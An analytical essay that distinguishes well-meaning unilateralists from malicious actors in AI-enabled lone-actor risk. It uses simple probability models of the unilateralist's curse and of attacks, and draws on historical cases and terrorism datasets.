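# Well-meaning unilateralists and malicious actors in the analysis of AI-enabled lone-actor risk

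## Two kinds of lone actor and the rule they share

In the study of AI risk, a lone actor is a person or very small group able to carry out a consequential act without anyone else's consent. Researchers worry about lone actors because AI systems can supply expertise and labour that once took an organisation to assemble, which lets more people act in ways that affect many others. Some of those people will do harm deliberately, and others will do it while trying to help. In 2016 the Oxford researchers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg formally analysed the second problem and named it the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a well-meaning group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody, so the group takes harmful actions too often. Writers on AI often stretch the idea to cover attackers too, but the remedies for the curse rely on a person's wish to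 do good, which most attackers lack.

Two hypothetical biologists, Ana and Ben, each use the same AI system to help work out how a flu virus could spread more easily between people, and each posts the full method online. Ana believes that vaccine developers need the method and that the benefit to them outweighs the danger. Ben hopes somebody will make the virus. In both cases somebody does, and the same number of people die. The AI system gave them the same help, and the posted text is identical. They differ in why they posted it, and so in what might have stopped them. A colleague could have changed Ana's mind by showing her that she had underrated the danger, but the same argument would have given Ben more reason to think his plan would work.

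Ana is a sincere unilateralist, someone who acts alone to serve the common good, relying on their own judgment of what serves it. Ben is a malicious actor, someone who wants the harm itself or knowingly uses it as a means to another end. This includes an extortionist who only wants money. "Sincere" describes only Ana's aim, so she can be wrong, be careless or break the law and still be sincere.

Many people fit neither description. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, and asks how long a government could keep that secret. Some physicists would work it out and tell colleagues to impress them. An opponent of the secrecy might publish it on principle. Careless or disgruntled laboratory staff would reveal it. Once the secret was out, the people destroying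 cities would include nihilists, extortionists and people who only wanted to see what would happen.

Careless actors are hard to classify because they may never have weighed the act. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, recount how researchers at OpenAI accidentally flipped a sign in the reward function while training GPT-2. While the researchers slept, the training pushed the model towards the most offensive text it could write. They hadn't overestimated the value of doing this, because they hadn't meant to do it. Self-interested actors are a different case. According to Grey and Segerie, Ford learned that the fuel tank of its Pinto would explode in rear-end collisions, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and kept building the car. A person could sell a dangerous AI tool on similar reasoning. Such a seller foresees the harm without wanting or using it,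 which falls short of malice as defined above, but doesn't consider the common good either. Ideological attackers do intend what nearly everyone else regards as grave harm, but they believe that it serves the good.

### The arithmetic of many actors

One piece of arithmetic covers all of these people. Suppose that N people are each able to carry out some act, and that each does so with probability p, independently of the others. Any one of them holds back with probability 1 − p. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one person acts is therefore

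P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and for any fixed p above zero this approaches 1 as N grows. Let p be one in a thousand. With ten people, P is about 1 per cent. With a hundred it is 9.5 per cent, with a thousand 63 per cent, and with five thousand more than 99 per cent. No individual has become any more dangerous along the way.

When N × p is small, P is close to N × p, so doubling the number of able people roughly doubles the risk. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) rely on this proportionality in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and argue that if AI assistants multiply that number by orders of magnitude, the risk of an engineered pandemic rises by orders of magnitude too. This argument is sound only if the newcomers are as likely to act as the people who are already able to. Years of training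 in virology probably select for traits besides skill, so the newcomers may be more or less likely to act, and it isn't obvious which.

The formula's other weak point is its assumption that people decide independently. People who take advice from the same mistaken source will tend to act or hold back together. In the extreme case, where either all of them act or none does, P equals p however large N is. Real groups fall between this extreme and full independence, so the formula probably overstates how fast risk rises with N among people who read the same papers and consult the same AI systems.

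N is the number of people who *can* act, whether or not anyone has authorised them. Bostrom gives the example of the Cold War, when more American officers had the physical ability to launch nuclear weapons than had the authority to do so.

The formula does not include motive. For someone like Ana, p is the chance that she overestimates a bad act's value by enough to think it good. For someone like Ben, p is the chance that he wants the harm, has the means and finds the opportunity. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, which is probably why people so easily mistake the two for one phenomenon.

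Bostrom distinguishes the two in note 10 of his paper. He begins with the general rule that where several actors each have some independent probability of acting unilaterally, the probability that someone acts tends to one as their number increases. He then reserves "unilateralist's curse" for a narrower case, in which the actors have "shared goals but discordant judgments" because of randomness in the evidence they meet or in their reasoning about it. If enough such people can act, he adds, someone is likely to make even a very unwise decision, such as publishing the design of a nuclear weapon.

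The note's placement fits this reading. It is attached to the sentence about the opponent of secrecy who publishes because the benefits seem to outweigh the risks. The people who blow up cities appear later, with a separate note on their motives, and he uses another term, the "apocalyptic residual", for the few who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. His typology of dangerous technologies makes a similar distinction. In one type, the apocalyptic residual causes the devastation, while in another, normally responsible people cause it by going ahead after an ordinary amount of scrutiny, without anyone having bad intentions.

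The distinction matters even though P heads towards 1 and the deaths are just as bad either way. In the narrower case, when Ana posts the method, the result is bad by her own standards. Had she known what would follow, she would have held back, and everyone else in a group of sincere people would have wanted her to. The group has failed at something all its members were trying to do, so they have a reason of their own to adopt some rule that prevents it. When Ben posts the method and people die, nothing has gone wrong by his standards, so he has no error to regret and no reason to want a rule.

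### Where analyses of AI risk draw the line

The 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues discusses both kinds of lone actor in a paragraph on "unilateral actors" in its chapter on malicious use. The paragraph starts from the general rule that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, it takes only one to cause devastation. Malicious actors are the clearest example, they write, "but recklessness can be equally dangerous". They give the example of a research team excited to release an AI system with biological research capabilities for anyone to use. The release would speed up research and might save lives, but it would also give the system to anyone who wanted to use it for bioweapons. A single team that thinks the benefits outweigh the risks can make that decision for everyone.

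The team is much like Ana, yet the same paper discusses it in a chapter defined by intent to cause harm. That placement is defensible, since the deaths in the example still come through an attacker, and the team enlarges N, the number of people able to attack. But the example involves two processes, and a reader who treats them as one will look for only one remedy. First the team's misjudgment raises N, and then someone malicious among those people kills.

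The paragraph also gives three accounts of what is wrong with the team: it is reckless, it is the "least risk-averse" group, and it believes the benefits exceed the risks. Only the last, if the belief is mistaken, is an example of the unilateralist's curse. A team that tolerates more risk may have estimated the dangers correctly and accepted them, in which case better estimates would not restrain it. The remedies that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for malicious use affect different people. Restricting access to the most dangerous models hinders would-be attackers, while legal liability for AI developers affects the team deciding whether to release.

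*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harm, draws a clearer line. It sorts risks partly by "which actor, if any, has bad intent", because different intentions call for different countermeasures. It defines misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm, against the intent of the developer. Ben is a misuser under this definition, but Ana isn't, however many people die.

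Ana is harder to classify. The nearest of their other categories is "mistakes", which requires that the user did not ask for or intend the harm and that *the AI system* did not know it would follow. They use "know" broadly, to include anything the system could in principle have predicted. If the system could have foreseen the outbreak, Ana's case is closer to their category of misalignment, meaning harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developers' intent. If it couldn't, her case is a mistake. Ana's own bad judgment doesn't affect the classification, which depends on what the system could have predicted.

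Shah and colleagues say that their categories are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, so this is a gap and hardly an error. The gap still matters in practice because they leave mistakes out of scope, reasoning that testing and other ordinary safety engineering have kept severe accidents very rare where no adversary is involved. That seems reasonable for a power grid, but it is less reassuring about a person who has heard the warnings, disagrees with them and can go ahead anyway. One of the two exceptions they allow is close to Ana's case: an AI system doing novel research might develop a harmful technology without anyone recognising the danger.

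Publications from 2026 mostly keep intent as the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides risks into misuse (deliberately using AI systems to cause harm), malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread deployment. Ana's case doesn't obviously fit any of these categories. If the AI system had misled her, it might count as a malfunction. If she had trusted the system too readily, it might count as "automation bias", which the experts treat as a systemic risk. If the system's answers were accurate and she weighed them badly, neither category fits. The experts too describe their categories as not exhaustive.

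*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could bring down civilization, describes *misuse* as cases in which the user supplies the harmful objective and the AI system may follow instructions. Ana's objective, by contrast, was to help vaccine developers. The paper treats a person's assisted capability as a function of their unaided capability, the AI's capability, and conditions such as the available tools and the restrictions on use. Motive is not one of these inputs, so on this account the same help makes both Ben and Ana more capable.

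The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) names one of its five risk areas "Misuse and Criminal Risks", which ties misuse to crime. It lists the proliferation of dangerous capabilities separately, under catastrophic and existential risks, where Ana's posting might fall because of its effects. So the literature's categories now clearly cover the attacker but largely omit the sincere unilateralist, whom Hendrycks and colleagues at least discussed.

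Any actual population contains both. If S sincere people each act with probability p_s, and M malicious people each act with probability p_m, the chance that at least one person acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p_s)^S × (1 − p_m)^M

An example with invented numbers shows how the two parts interact. Suppose 1,000 sincere people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, and ten malicious people each have a one-in-ten chance. P is then about 87 per cent. It would fall only to 65 per cent if every sincere person were persuaded to hold back, to 63 per cent if every malicious person were shut out instead, and to 64 per cent if a measure halved each person's probability.

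Very few real measures affect both actors so evenly. Shah and colleagues observe that societies restrain deliberate harm partly by making it impossible, as when police intercept an attack, and partly by making it unappealing, as with the threat of prison. An interception would stop Ana as surely as Ben. The threat of prison might do little to deter Ana, who is convinced that she is saving lives, while a good argument about the dangers of the method would matter a great deal to her and not at all to Ben. Evaluating a proposed safeguard therefore requires asking whose p it changes, and by how much.

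## How sincere people come to do harm: the unilateralist's curse

A sincere person does something harmful only after judging it to be good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) presents a mathematical model of how often a group will make this mistake. In one hypothetical case, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the downsides and goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost a degree. This happens even though most of the countries judged correctly and all of them may have wanted what was best for the world.

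### The model step by step

Suppose that N people can each carry out some act. They share a goal: each wants to act if the act would do more good than harm, and to hold back otherwise. The act's true value, V*, is its real net effect on the common good. Nobody can observe V* directly, so each person forms an estimate:

estimate = V* + d

Here d is that person's estimation error, which is as likely to be positive as negative and is independent of everyone else's. Each person acts if their own estimate is above zero.

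If the act is harmful, V* is negative, and a person will act only if their error is large enough to outweigh it, which means that d must exceed −V*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x (the cumulative distribution function of the errors). Then each person acts with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). Putting this p into the earlier formula for many actors, P = 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives

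P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation, σ, of 1, and V* is −1, so the act is bad by about one typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so a person deciding alone would wrongly act 15.9 per cent of the time. The chance that someone acts rises to 29 per cent with two people, 49.9 per cent with four, 57.8 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance passes 50 per cent with four people, but the exact figure is just below that.

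Although one member's error is enough to bring about a bad act, a group misses a good act only if every member errs. If V* is +1, one person would wrongly hold back 15.9 per cent of the time, but five people would all hold back only about once in 10,000 cases.

### Why unbiased people make a biased group

The group leans towards action because its decision depends on the highest estimate, even though nobody in the model is an optimist by temperament and the errors average zero. Among five people, the largest error averages +1.16. If V* is −1, the highest estimate therefore averages +0.16, which favours the act. The largest error averages about 2.5 among a hundred people and 3.2 among a thousand.

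If the same five people averaged their estimates, the result would be wrongly positive only 1.3 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group judgment. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to move closer to the truth, while its highest estimate tends to move further above it.

Economists already knew this problem from auctions as the winner's curse. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Several companies bid to drill in the same place, where the oil is worth roughly the same to all of them. Each company's experts estimate the amount of oil, some too high and some too low, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win and then be disappointed. Thaler and Imas (2025) point out in *Economics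 anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* that the auctions a company wins are not a random sample of its bids.

An experiment Thaler describes shows that even a cautious group can suffer the winner's curse. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students in Boston. Each jar was worth $8. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. Pessimism likewise weakens the unilateralist's curse without removing it. If everyone in the worked example underrated the act by an extra 1, it would take 31 people instead of five to make a mistaken act more likely than not.

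Overbidders lose their own money, which gives them some chance to learn from their mistakes. Even so, Thaler reports that they learn slowly. When 69 business students repeated a related bidding problem twenty times, with feedback after each round, only five learned to avoid the loss. A sincere unilateralist may act only once, and most of the harm falls on other people.

### When one person can block

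The curse also works in reverse when any one person can stop something good, because the most pessimistic person then decides for everyone. Suppose five people must all agree before a project goes ahead, and its true value is +1. If each has a 15.9 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, at least one of them blocks the project 57.8 per cent of the time. If five people were each free to act alone, at least one would carry out an act worth −1 just as often.

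Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. They acknowledge that some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from honest disagreement about what a resolution would achieve. Giving everyone a veto over a dangerous act therefore replaces a bias toward action with a bias toward inaction, which may be worthwhile if the act could be catastrophic but not if it's probably useful.

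### How bad an act can be and still happen by mistake

When V* is −1, an ordinary error can hide the harm. Worse acts require larger errors, and large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. A thousand people have a 74 per cent chance of producing at least one mistaken act when V* is −3, but only about a 0.03 per cent chance when it is −5. Raising the chance at −5 to a half would take about 2.4 million people. If errors do follow this distribution, sincere people will often do moderately harmful things but almost never obviously terrible ones.

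That reassuring conclusion depends on the tails of the distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. A normal distribution has thin tails. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped, but its tails are heavy. Far into its tail, the probability of an error above a given size falls to roughly an eighth when that size doubles, whereas under the normal distribution it falls almost to zero. The table compares the two, using a scale of 1 for the t distribution.

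| True value (V*) | One person, normal | 1,000 people, normal | One person, heavy-tailed | 1,000 people, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15.9% | over 99.9% | 19.6% | over 99.9% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 74% | 2.9% | over 99.9% |
| −5 | 0.00003% | 0.03% | 0.8% | over 99.9% |
| −10 | almost zero | almost zero | 0.1% | 66% |

Part of this gap arises because the t distribution is more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.73 at this scale. Rescaling it to a standard deviation of 1, for a fairer comparison, lowers the chance for 1,000 people at V* = −5 from near certainty to 80 per cent, which is still far higher than 0.03 per cent.

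A few erratic people can give a whole population's errors a heavy tail. Suppose that 999 people in every thousand make normal errors with a σ of 1, while the remaining person has a badly mistaken picture of the world and makes errors ten times as large. The standard deviation for the whole population rises only from 1 to 1.05, but the chance that someone in a random thousand acts when V* = −5 rises from 0.03 per cent to 27 per cent. A study of a few hundred people would probably include no one like this, so it's hard to tell which kind of tail a real population has.

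Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, prove that P rises towards 1 as N grows unless errors have a maximum size and the act is worse than that maximum. If nobody could misjudge an act's value by more than 4, nobody would do an act worth −5 by mistake, even if a billion people were able to do it. Human misjudgment seems unlikely to have such a limit.

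The size of a typical error matters as much as the shape of the tails. V* = −5 means that the act is five typical errors below zero, so it measures how obviously bad the act is, not how many people it would kill. If σ doubles to 2, the same act is only 2.5 typical errors below zero, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 people with normally distributed errors goes ahead rises from 0.03 per cent to 99.8 per cent.

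This is a serious problem for rare catastrophes. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that data on such risks are scarce, so people rely on theoretical models and reach very different views about what to do. His example is research that alters flu viruses, where an escape or a bioterrorist's use of the methods would be unlikely but extremely harmful. The researchers defended their work with ordinary safety reviews, which were not designed for dangers of that size. If this argument is right, σ is likely to be largest for some of the most damaging acts, and thin tails would offer little protection against them.

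### Rotblat's disclosure and Austin's rabbits

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, thought of the atomic bomb in February 1939, after finding that a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that could split others. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls trying to push the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. He also feared German scientists might have fewer scruples. That August, according to CERN Courier, he confided to a colleague in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, that a bomb was feasible. He later made the same case to the physicist James Chadwick in Liverpool.

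When war broke out in September, Rotblat decided that Britain's side needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In the model's terms, his estimate of the value of working on it had risen above zero. He joined the American bomb project in early 1944 and saw from the enormous effort it required that his fear of a German bomb was "ungrounded". Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its project long before, and he resigned. Bostrom and colleagues add that he had also underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

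Rotblat is a good example of a sincere person who discovers his own estimation error, but a weaker example of one person deciding for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues credit his disclosure with triggering the British bomb project, but Britain set up its committee on the bomb in response to a March 1940 memorandum by two other physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. The project might well have gone ahead if Rotblat had kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues also think it may be too soon to say whether the disclosure did more harm than good.

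The harm is much clearer in the case of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in the Australian colony of Victoria. In 1859 he had wild rabbits sent from England for hunting on his estate, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, tested the old story that his rabbits started the invasion. They analysed DNA from 187 rabbits, including 62 from mainland Australia, and found that all but five of the mainland rabbits belonged to a single related group. Genetic diversity in this group fell with distance from Austin's estate, and the group's British ancestry pointed to the part of England where his family had caught the animals. The descendants of the 24 rabbits that arrived on the ship spread across the continent in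 about fifty years, and rabbits now cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year.

Alves and colleagues cite records of more than 90 importations of rabbits to mainland Australia before Austin's, although Bostrom and colleagues present him as the one person who acted when many others could have done so. At least 30 per cent of these earlier importations reportedly involved releases into the wild, but none set off a continental invasion. The earlier rabbits were mostly domestic, and Alves and colleagues argue that Austin's were better suited to the country because of their wild ancestry.

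Austin's release of rabbits looked like earlier releases that others had carried out safely. Their experience would have misled a careful neighbour too, so people's errors about rabbits were probably not independent. The model also assumes that an act has the same value whoever carries it out, but here the result depended on which rabbits a person released. Austin also seems to have been thinking mainly of his own hunting, so he was at best a borderline case of a sincere unilateralist.

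### What the model assumes

The model requires a shared standard of value, so that people who knew all the facts would agree about V*. Real disagreements are often about values as well as facts. In 1979 the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. They believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite, and that opening it to public debate outweighed the harm of helping more countries build the bomb. Someone could know exactly how much the article would help those countries and still disagree that the debate outweighed the harm. In such a case, calling one side's view an "error" assumes the answer to a moral question.

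The model also assumes that a single decision is enough to cause the harm. Armstrong describes a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The chemist should almost certainly pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist partly to catch such dangers. No similar stage follows when someone posts a method for making a virus, so the model fits Ana, the well-meaning biologist from the earlier example, much better than it fits the chemist.

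Independence is a simplifying assumption here, as it was in the general formula. If half the variance in everyone's errors comes from a shared source, such as a misleading study, then with normal errors and V* = −3, the chance that at least one of a thousand people acts falls from 74 per cent to about 17 per cent, because the most optimistic person's estimate is closer to everyone else's.

People in the model also act on first impressions, without considering why others with the same opportunity have held back. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a blog post on the 2016 paper, accepts the formal result but objects that it depends on this lapse in rationality. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree and discuss how a rational person would correct for it. But the auction experiments suggest that the lapse is common. Thaler reports that construction managers, who bid for contracts in their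 jobs, did no better than students in an unfamiliar auction.

Finally, the model assumes that people are sincere, which determines how the risk changes with the stakes. If the virus is deadlier, V* is lower, so Ana would need a larger error to think that posting the method was a good idea, and her p falls. Ben wants somebody to make the virus, so he needs no such error to act. A deadlier virus doesn't deter him and may make the plan more attractive.

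## How intent to harm becomes an attack: motive, means and opportunity

Ben, the biologist who posts a method for making a virus in the hope that somebody will use it, has a motive for mass killing. Many people with such a motive never act on it, because an attack also takes means and an opportunity. Suppose that M people have access to some dangerous technology, and let q be the chance that any given one of them wants to do the harm, can do it, tries and succeeds. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attack is

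P = 1 − (1 − q)^M

In the earlier formula for a mixed population, M counted only malicious people. Here it counts everyone with access, and since nearly all of them would never consider an attack, q can be tiny. Even so, if q is one in a million and M is one million, P is 63 per cent. With ten million people it exceeds 99.9 per cent.

Four separate chances make up q:

q = (wants to) × (can, among those who want to) × (tries, among those who want to and can) × (succeeds, among those who try)

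If one person in a thousand wants to do the harm, and a tenth of those who reach each of the other three steps get through it, q is one in a million. Halving any of the four chances halves q, so in this calculation police who stop half of all attempts achieve as much as a programme that dissuades half of all would-be attackers. The second chance is the share of *would-be attackers* who have the ability, which may be very different from the share of the whole population who have it.

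### Why warnings don't restrain an attacker

A sincere person becomes less likely to act as the harm becomes more obvious. If errors are normally distributed, a million sincere people have a 25 per cent chance of producing a mistaken act when V*, the act's true value, is −5, but only a 0.1 per cent chance when V* is −6. If q, the chance that a person with access attacks, stays at one in a million, a million people with access have a 63 per cent chance of producing an attack in both cases.

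With these numbers, mistakes are a bigger danger than attacks until V* falls to about −4.75, where the two risks are equal. Attacks are the bigger danger for acts worse than that. If errors follow the heavy-tailed t distribution described earlier, the crossing point moves to about −100. The claim that malice matters more than error for the very worst acts therefore depends on an assumption about how badly wrong sincere people can be.

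For some attackers, q rises as the harm becomes clearer. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) report in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own bioterror programme. The same warning might have made Ana, the well-meaning biologist, hold back.

The size of a harm is a separate question from how obvious it is. Many attackers want limited harm and have no use for a weapon that kills too many people. An extortionist, for example, needs someone left to pay. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that terrorist groups that depend on local people for recruits and money risk losing both if they kill indiscriminately. Bostrom likewise thinks that far fewer people would use or threaten to use a nuclear weapon than are willing to hack a city's computers for ransom. So q probably falls as attacks get deadlier,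 but this is because fewer people want the result, and better evidence about the result won't reduce their number any further.

### Easy nukes and the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom imagines a history he calls "easy nukes", in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His reason for expecting cities to burn in it is close to the attack formula. He argues that a person picked at random has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause this kind of destruction. He lists ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, mental illness, nihilism, extortion and curiosity as possible motives. Even if a government dealt with one of these motives, it would still face people with the others.

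The apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilization even if they would lose a great deal themselves, can cause devastation only if some of them have the power to do it. Real nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. As far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had a nuclear weapon. In the hypothetical easy-nukes world, everyone has the power to cause devastation, including the whole residual.

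How easy a technology must be before it endangers civilization depends on how much damage one use does. Bostrom compares two cases in which making a weapon takes five semi-skilled people a year. If their work produces one bulky, fairly small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it produces a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group has to succeed.

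In the first case the number of attacks matters more than the chance of at least one. The expected number is M × q, so if 100 million people could each build a bomb and q were one in a million, about 100 cities would be destroyed. A hundred people who each wanted to destroy one city could together end civilization, even if none of them intended that or knew about the others. They would be a larger group than the people bent on ending the world whom the phrase "apocalyptic residual" suggests.

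There is little doubt that some such people exist, but their number is much harder to estimate and may change. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack of this kind, the idea would occur to people everywhere. If so, would-be attackers are not independent, and q could stay low for years and then jump.

### Whether ability and motive have been kept apart

Few people with the skill to cause mass death seem to want to. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that this is not a coincidence. He describes the kind of person who could release a plague as probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. The typical disturbed loner who wants to kill many people has none of these things. Ability and motive may therefore be negatively correlated.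 An AI system that could guide an ordinary person through the work step by step would give the loner the biologist's ability without the biologist's reasons to hold back.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that in a population of a million, 1,000 people have the ability to cause a mass killing and 1,000 have the wish. If the two traits were unrelated, about one person would be expected to have both. If people with the ability were only a tenth as likely as others to have the wish, the expected number would be about 0.1. If AI then gave everyone the ability, all 1,000 people with the wish could act on it. That would be a thousandfold increase if the traits had been unrelated, and a ten-thousandfold increase if they had been negatively correlated as described.

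Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that risk rises in proportion to the number of people able to make a pathogen. If Amodei is right, people who newly gain this ability are more likely to attack than those who already have it, so risk rises faster than the number of people able to make one.

Studies finding that many terrorists are relatively well educated seem to contradict him. He replies that when attacks are difficult, nearly all the people who carry them out will be capable, even if capable people seldom want to attack. In the invented example, only the skilled thousand could carry out the killing, so any killer would be one of them. The reply is logically sound, but it means that the backgrounds of successful attackers can't confirm his theory. Better evidence would come from people who wanted to attack but failed or never tried.

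Amodei's examples of people with both traits are Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. The letters killed five people and infected 17 others, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

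An organisation can also combine the two traits by recruiting. Seiichi Endo, a member of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola. The cult's best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used the nerve gas sarin and killed 14 people. Endo's failure suggests that even a motivated group needs more than expert knowledge to make a biological weapon. Amodei thinks that making one has become substantially easier since then. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), evidence on how much AI helps is mixed, and practical laboratory skill remains a barrier for novices.

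He also raises an objection of his own, which he considers the best one. Most violent individuals may not want to use biological weapons, even with expert help. A germ might infect the attacker and is hard to aim at chosen victims. Spreading disease also doesn't fit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have, and months of careful work would take more patience than most of them have. In the model's terms, AI might raise the share of would-be attackers who *can* act while the share who *try* stays close to zero.

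Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, have been very patient. He also notes that the methods killers prefer change over time: serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings later became more common, without any new technology to explain the shift. This seems a good reason not to rely on killers' current preferences, but a weaker reason to expect an attack soon. Amodei himself would bet against one happening the instant it becomes widely possible.

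### The record of attacks

After Aum's attacks, several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), published about 25 years later. NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, lists Aum's subway attack among the closest cases to a mass-destruction attack by a non-state group. It also lists the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed several thousand people but counts only if it was sabotage.

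The fullest record comes from START, a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, summarises its database of 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which violent non-state actors pursued or used these weapons. Only 284 of the events reached an attack or an attempt, and 65 are known to have killed anyone. The weapons are known to have killed 546 people, or about 16 a year worldwide, but the true total is probably higher because public records for 28 of the attacks are too incomplete to count the dead. Individuals account for 14.2 per cent of events and formal groups for 64.4 per cent.

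The database gives Amodei some support. The perpetrators generally lacked significant chemical or biological skill, and Binder found that sophisticated biological work was extremely rare and occurred only in crimes involving insiders. But there is little sign of growing interest, because events have generally declined since about 2000. The last year with more than ten was 2017.

Lone actors have been less ambitious than groups. Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, found that plots by individuals and small independent cells were cruder, smaller and less frequent than those by formal organisations. But their plots were more likely to become attacks. Among 458 events from 1990 to 2011, according to START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, 51 per cent of those involving lone actors or small cells became attacks, compared with 42 per cent of those involving formal organisations.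 One reason may be that lone actors choose easier projects. Police may also hear about fewer of their plots in advance, in which case many abandoned ones never entered the database.

Ackerman and Pinson also found that lone actors largely fit their ambitions to their capabilities. The past record can't show which of two explanations for this is right, and much of the disagreement about AI and lone attackers depends on the answer. Perhaps most of these people only ever wanted limited harm, such as poisoning a particular enemy, and better tools would make little difference to them. Or perhaps they settled for limited harm because they knew they could do no more, and would aim higher with expert help.

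A record without catastrophic attacks does not show that q is small either. If such attacks occur at random at a constant average rate, a rate of one every 12 years would still leave about a 5 per cent chance of 35 years without one. The record counts against predictions of an attack every few years but is compatible with a rate that most people would find alarming. It also comes from a period when hardly any attackers had capable AI.

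Uncertainty about q makes a single best guess misleading. Suppose a million people have access, and an analyst thinks q is equally likely to be one in 100,000, one in a million, one in ten million, one in 100 million or one in a billion. The middle value gives a 9.5 per cent chance of an attack. Averaging the chances across all five gives about 35 per cent, almost all of it from the two highest values. The result therefore depends mainly on how much weight the analyst gives the most pessimistic estimates, and the record contains little evidence for choosing that weight.

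### Malice compared with carelessness

Some researchers on AI governance argue that a malevolent person with control over very advanced AI would be far more dangerous than an irresponsible one. An irresponsible person might not care enough to avoid a risk of human extinction, but a malevolent person might try to increase that risk or aim for something worse than extinction. Malevolent people also seem more likely to seek power, since traits such as narcissism often go with a desire for it. They also seem more likely to try to make their control permanent.

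This argument is persuasive as a comparison between two individuals, but the total danger also depends on the size of each group, and irresponsible people are far more numerous. If a malevolent person is 100 times as likely as an irresponsible one to cause a catastrophe, but there are 1,000 irresponsible people for each malevolent one, irresponsible people will cause ten out of every eleven catastrophes. If the catastrophes that malevolent people cause are also twenty times as bad, malevolent people will account for two thirds of the total harm. Without good estimates of these ratios, the argument doesn't show which group deserves more attention.

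Irresponsible people also have the practical advantage of being able to work openly, with colleagues, funding and good equipment, while an attacker usually has to hide. They are therefore more likely to discover something dangerous, which an attacker can then use.

### When sincere people supply the means

An attacker doesn't have to invent a weapon if someone else publishes the method. Bostrom and colleagues open their paper on the unilateralist's curse with a hypothetical group of vaccine researchers who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. Lewis and colleagues note more generally that people can produce dangerous information without wanting, or even being able, to misuse it.

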